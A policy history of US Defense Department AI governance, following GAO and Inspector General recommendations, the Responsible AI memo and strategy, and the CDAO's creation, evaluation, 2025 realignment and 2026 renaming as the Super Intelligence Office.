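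The CDAO issued a memo on terminology on 1 September 2023. According to GAO, the memo aligned the department's data management terms with those of the US intelligence community. For AI terms, officials said they would draw on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body. GAO closed the recommendation based on the memo and the officials' stated plan.

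GAO's one open recommendation concerns collaboration. In 2022, GAO found that the department's organisations worked together formally and informally but lacked final guidance on who was responsible for what. Officials later promised a charter for the CDAO and a directive setting out the Components' roles. The department issued the charter in November 2024 but had not issued the directive by August 2025, when it reorganised the CDAO and ordered changes to the office's chartering directive. The OIG had closed its own recommendation for a collaboration strategy by March 2022. Without a full division of responsibilities, the services could begin joint work but would find it harder to decide which of them should lead or pay.

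GAO made no recommendation on the classification guide or on legal and privacy procedures, so its review provides no comparable check on those closures. The DoD OIG returned to the wider subject of AI governance in November 2024, when its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the CDAO was overdue with an AI policy and a plan for implementing the department's AI strategy. The JAIC Director's original deadline for presenting a formal AI policy was 30 March 2020.

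## The Responsible AI memo, the 2022 strategy and the CDAO as corrective steps

Between May 2021 and June 2022, the department issued a memo and then a strategy on Responsible AI (RAI), its term for putting its AI ethical principles into practice. It also replaced the JAIC with a more powerful office, the CDAO. These steps related to several problems raised in the 2020 audit, but no known DoD or OIG document describes any of them as a response to it, so the link is inferred from timing and subject matter. All three steps came too late to explain the four closures before April 2021.

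### The 2021 memo

The Department of Defense (2021) issued Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks's memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, on 26 May. Hicks reaffirmed the principles of February 2020, under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. She then set six tenets for applying them:

- Governance: oversight and clear RAI policies, both within Components and across the department.
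- Warfighter trust: training and testing, with real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk while the department develops and buys AI.
- Requirements validation: RAI in the formal requirements that define what a new system must do.
- Ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, companies and allies.
- Workforce: recruiting and training people who understand RAI.

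Hicks assigned the JAIC to coordinate this work. She gave the military departments and 15 other offices 14 days to name representatives to an RAI Working Council, and the JAIC then had 30 days to train them. The council had to produce a first version of an RAI strategy within 90 days and a final one within 150 days, by 23 October 2021. It also had to give Hicks recommendations on purchasing AI within 120 days and a plan for building a body of RAI experts by 1 October.

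The Inspector General was among the officials who had to send a representative to the council, so the OIG could have raised its open recommendations there while the JAIC was still working on three of them. There is no public evidence that it did, and Hicks's memo did not mention the audit.

### The 2022 strategy

The department published the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline for the final version. It divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned these to particular organisations, according to an October 2026 GAO review of responsible AI. The lines of effort were meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the ethical principles throughout an AI system's life.

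Under the strategy, the CDAO writes the guidance and policy, while Components do most of the work and find their own money and staff for it. CDAO officials told GAO that appointing or hiring RAI leads was one of the first tasks Components completed. This division of work suits a department whose AI ranges from maintenance tools to weapons. But the auditors had complained in 2020 that each Component was managing AI in its own way, and the strategy still relies on Components to put common guidance into practice.

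The strategy produced the RAI Toolkit, which the CDAO dates to November 2023. Project teams can use it to identify and track how well their work follows the ethical principles. The toolkit is voluntary and meant for checking individual projects, so it could not give the department a complete list of them, though it sounds similar to the tracking process in Recommendation A.1.d.

### The creation of the CDAO

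Hicks announced the CDAO on 8 December 2021, and the office started work on 1 February 2022. Her December memo made it the successor to the JAIC and put it in charge of the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The memo also brought the Chief Data Officer into the new office. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) added a fourth organisation, the office that ran the Advana data platform.

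The merger was incomplete. A 2019 law required the Chief Data Officer to report through the DoD CIO, so Hicks could only align that official's work with the CDAO's. She told the CDAO to draft a proposal asking Congress to change the law.

Of the three steps, creating the CDAO did the most to address the JAIC's complaint that it had lacked authority. The JAIC had started under the CIO, whereas the head of the CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary. The office had access to all DoD data, could buy technology, and could use the Secretary's authority within its field unless a law or presidential order prevented it.

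Hicks also limited the CDAO's authority. In the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), she gave the CDAO the lead on RAI policy and on moving AI from operational prototypes into use. The CIO kept cybersecurity, cloud services and networks, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering led AI policy for earlier-stage research. Hicks wanted a permanent charter to settle the details by 1 June 2022.

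### Which recommendations the three steps could have answered

| Recommendation | Possible contribution |
|---|---|
| A.1.a to A.1.d: definition, classification guide, inventory and tracking | None to the closures, which came first |
| A.1.e: central repository | The CDAO inherited the JAIC's platform in February 2022, by which time the JAIC had already built it or was still working on it |
| A.1.f: legal and privacy standards | The 2021 memo brought lawyers and privacy officials into the RAI Working Council |
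| A.1.g: collaboration strategy | The 2021 memo created a forum for many offices, and the CDAO later combined several of them |

The 2022 strategy came after the OIG had closed all seven recommendations, so it could not have been the evidence for closing any of them, although the JAIC might have used an earlier draft.

The case for counting Hicks's Responsible AI memo as a corrective step is strongest for recommendation A.1.f, which Deasy had wanted to extend to the ethical use of AI. The memo covers that subject and was issued while the recommendation was open. However, the OIG wanted a signed copy of standard operating procedures, and the memo contains none. It gives project teams no instructions on when to consult a lawyer or how to handle personal information. The memo may have helped the JAIC get agreement on such procedures, but it is unlikely to have satisfied the OIG by itself.

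The case for A.1.g is weaker. The auditors wanted someone to find similar projects and bring their owners together. Hicks told the RAI Working Council to coordinate policy, training and purchasing, but did not give it that task. The CDAO was better placed to do it, but had existed for only two months when the OIG published its first list without any of the governance items.

Hicks also gave other reasons for acting. She presented the RAI memo as a way to apply the ethical principles, and GAO traces that work back to 2019, before the audit came out. She justified the CDAO as a way to align the department's data and AI work more closely. The audit may have added to the pressure for both, but both could have happened without it.

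### The OIG's 2024 evaluation of the CDAO

The DoD OIG completed its evaluation of the CDAO on 14 November 2024. The evaluators had planned to examine the office's strategy and policy as well as how it bought and developed AI. They dropped AI buying and development from the evaluation when they found that the strategy and policy work was unfinished. In 2020, the auditors had similarly narrowed their audit after finding no governance framework.

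The evaluation ran from January 2023 to June 2024. The evaluators read Hicks's memos, draft policies, correspondence and records of meetings. They interviewed officials from the CDAO, the CIO's office, the privacy and civil liberties office, and the office of the Director of Administration and Management, which handles charters. None of the four offices they listed belongs to a military service, and they did not describe inspecting any AI projects. The evaluation is therefore good evidence about headquarters policy but contains little evidence about how Components governed their AI.

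#### The overdue plan and policy

In November 2023, the department issued a new strategy for data, analytics and AI, which replaced its 2018 AI strategy. The CDAO was supposed to follow it with an implementation plan, but the plan was still a draft in June 2024. Officials said the strategy had taken longer than expected. A working group with people from 44 DoD organisations had met twice that spring and was developing ways to measure progress.

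The policy was delayed much longer. It consisted of the CDAO's charter (DoD Directive 5105.UW) and a more detailed instruction on data and AI activities (DoD Instruction 8410.dd), with letters standing in for the final numbers. The charter was already two years overdue, which officials blamed on the need to consult the whole department and a shortage of policy staff in the Director of Administration and Management's office.

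The delay left the CDAO and the CIO disagreeing about what counted as "digital infrastructure" and worried that their responsibilities overlapped. The confusion can be traced to Hicks's two memos of 1 February 2022. In one she told the CDAO to create digital infrastructure for AI, and in the other she left core infrastructure with the CIO. The evaluators also found more than 60 laws, directives and other documents that still named one of the CDAO's four predecessors as their owner. The two drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of them.

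By then the CDAO and the CIO were still working on a database to define and account for AI spending across the department, more than three years after the OIG had closed the recommendations on an inventory and a tracking process.

#### The recommendations and the reply

In Recommendation 1.a, the OIG asked the CDAO to complete and publish the implementation plan, define key terms in it, and explain how the CDAO and Components would measure progress. In Recommendation 1.b, it asked the CDAO to review the existing guidance, decide what to cancel or absorb, and then approve the charter and the instruction.

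John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, replied on 17 September 2024 without agreeing or disagreeing with either recommendation. He disputed the finding that the office lacked an approved plan, saying the CDAO had emailed implementation guidance to data leaders across the department and was already following it. In his view, the guidance did not need a separate signature because the strategy was already signed. He dated the email to 12 March 2023, almost eight months before the strategy came out, so he probably meant 2024.

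Turner accepted that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, but he wanted the OIG to attribute this to the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead of the missing plan. The OIG refused because it had no evidence for that explanation. This was reasonable for an evaluation based on four headquarters offices, although the 2020 auditors had described Components running their AI projects separately.

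The CDAO then gave the OIG a finished version of the guidance, and the OIG closed Recommendation 1.a in the same report that announced it. Turner had said that the key terms belonged in formal policy, so the OIG moved the requirement to define them to 1.b. It left 1.b open until the department had published both the charter and the instruction, including the terms. When 1.a closed, the department had a plan, but the definitions the OIG had asked for were still missing.

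#### What the OIG credited to earlier reforms

The evaluators described the 2022 RAI strategy and the toolkit as background and did not judge whether either had worked. They credited the CDAO with speeding up its policy work during the evaluation and with taking over two data-sharing instructions from the CIO in March 2024. They did not mention the 2020 audit. In the DoD OIG's press release, Inspector General Robert Storch called the evaluation "an important first step" in assessing the department's AI efforts, which suggests he did not see it as a follow-up to the earlier audit.

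#### The status of Recommendation 1.b

The department completed the charter four days after the date of the evaluation. The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), numbered Directive 5105.89, took effect on 18 November and has the same title as the draft charter. It cancels five documents, including the 2018 memo that created the JAIC. It also makes the CDAO responsible for "digital services", such as code, data, software and training, instead of "digital infrastructure", the most disputed phrase in Hicks's 2022 memo.

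Many of the duties in the charter resemble the 2020 recommendations. The CDAO must develop an overarching framework and standards for AI, maintain a catalogue of the department's data, help Components share data and models, and account for privacy in its work. It can also classify information up to the top secret level. The charter only assigns these duties, whereas the OIG had asked the JAIC in 2020 for the finished framework.

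The department does not appear to have published the instruction by December 2026. If it has not, recommendation 1.b remains open, because the charter meets only part of the OIG's condition. The charter's glossary explains abbreviations but does not define AI or any related term. The CDAO published an AI lexicon in September 2024 but filed it under education and training, and Turner had said that month that the definitions belonged in formal policy.

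In its 2026 review, GAO cited the charter and the RAI strategy as the sources of the CDAO's role. Officials told GAO that the office's policy branch still planned to write new AI policy or adjust its existing policy. GAO also gave the department's definition of AI in the wording of the 2018 strategy, which Deasy had defended in 2020.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

#### The CDAO's place in the department

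On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said the move would connect research more closely with operational use and settle long-term responsibility for the department's main AI platforms. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the JAIC's first director, thought the force would take it as a sign that AI was not a priority.

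Shanahan's concern deserves weight because he had run an AI office from a lower position. The CDAO now had an official between it and the Deputy Secretary, as the JAIC did when it reported to the CIO. But Feinberg said the office would keep its legal responsibilities. An under secretary who controls research and engineering may also be able to help it more than the CIO could help the JAIC. The reporting line alone does not determine whether Components will follow the CDAO's policies.

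The Department of War confirmed the new arrangement in January 2026. Its *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* lists the CDAO as one of six organisations under the Under Secretary, who is also the department's chief technology officer. Another is the Strategic Capabilities Office, which disputed one of the security recommendations in 2020. Cameron Stanley became head of the CDAO at the same time.

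#### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its new AI strategy on 9 January, one of three memos that day. Its main aim is speed. GAO reported that the strategy set new timelines for developing AI, called for an "AI first" force and directed the department to measure how new AI affects its missions.

The strategy also changed what the department means by Responsible AI, which now involves using models without supplier policies that might restrict lawful military uses and treating objectivity as a main criterion when buying a model. Harper (2026) reported in October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department had sent its purchasing officials guidance on President Donald Trump's related demands for "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality.

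The 2021 memo and the 2022 strategy nevertheless appear to remain in force. The 2024 charter cancelled neither, and in October 2026 GAO still described both as part of the department's responsible AI guidance. The new strategy still permits only lawful uses. But if suppliers can no longer forbid particular uses, the department has to rely more on its own legal and privacy procedures, which A.1.f addressed.

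In a second memo dated 9 January, the department ordered a restructuring of Advana, the platform that had absorbed key parts of the JAIC's planned repository. According to *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), the new structure has a War Data Platform for sharing trusted data, a separate financial management service, and application services.

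#### How the RAI guidance was working in 2026

GAO found that the CDAO had supported RAI since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define who does what in its forum for resolving RAI issues and how often the forum meets, and that it address the need for RAI staff. Hicks's memo had included both subjects five years earlier. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admitted some weapons and other AI projects did not closely follow the department's guidelines.

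CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI, so comparing this figure with the 446 projects on the auditors' updated list does not show whether the department was using more AI or less.

#### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. The office's programmes and partnerships continued. In September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official correspondence, reports, websites and job titles.

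Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term did not change existing AI rules. The office's redesigned website named only Stanley and his principal deputy, and spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, its best-known programme. The order makes the OIG's outstanding request for key terms harder to meet. The department would probably have to call all its AI "super intelligence" in a new instruction, while researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence.
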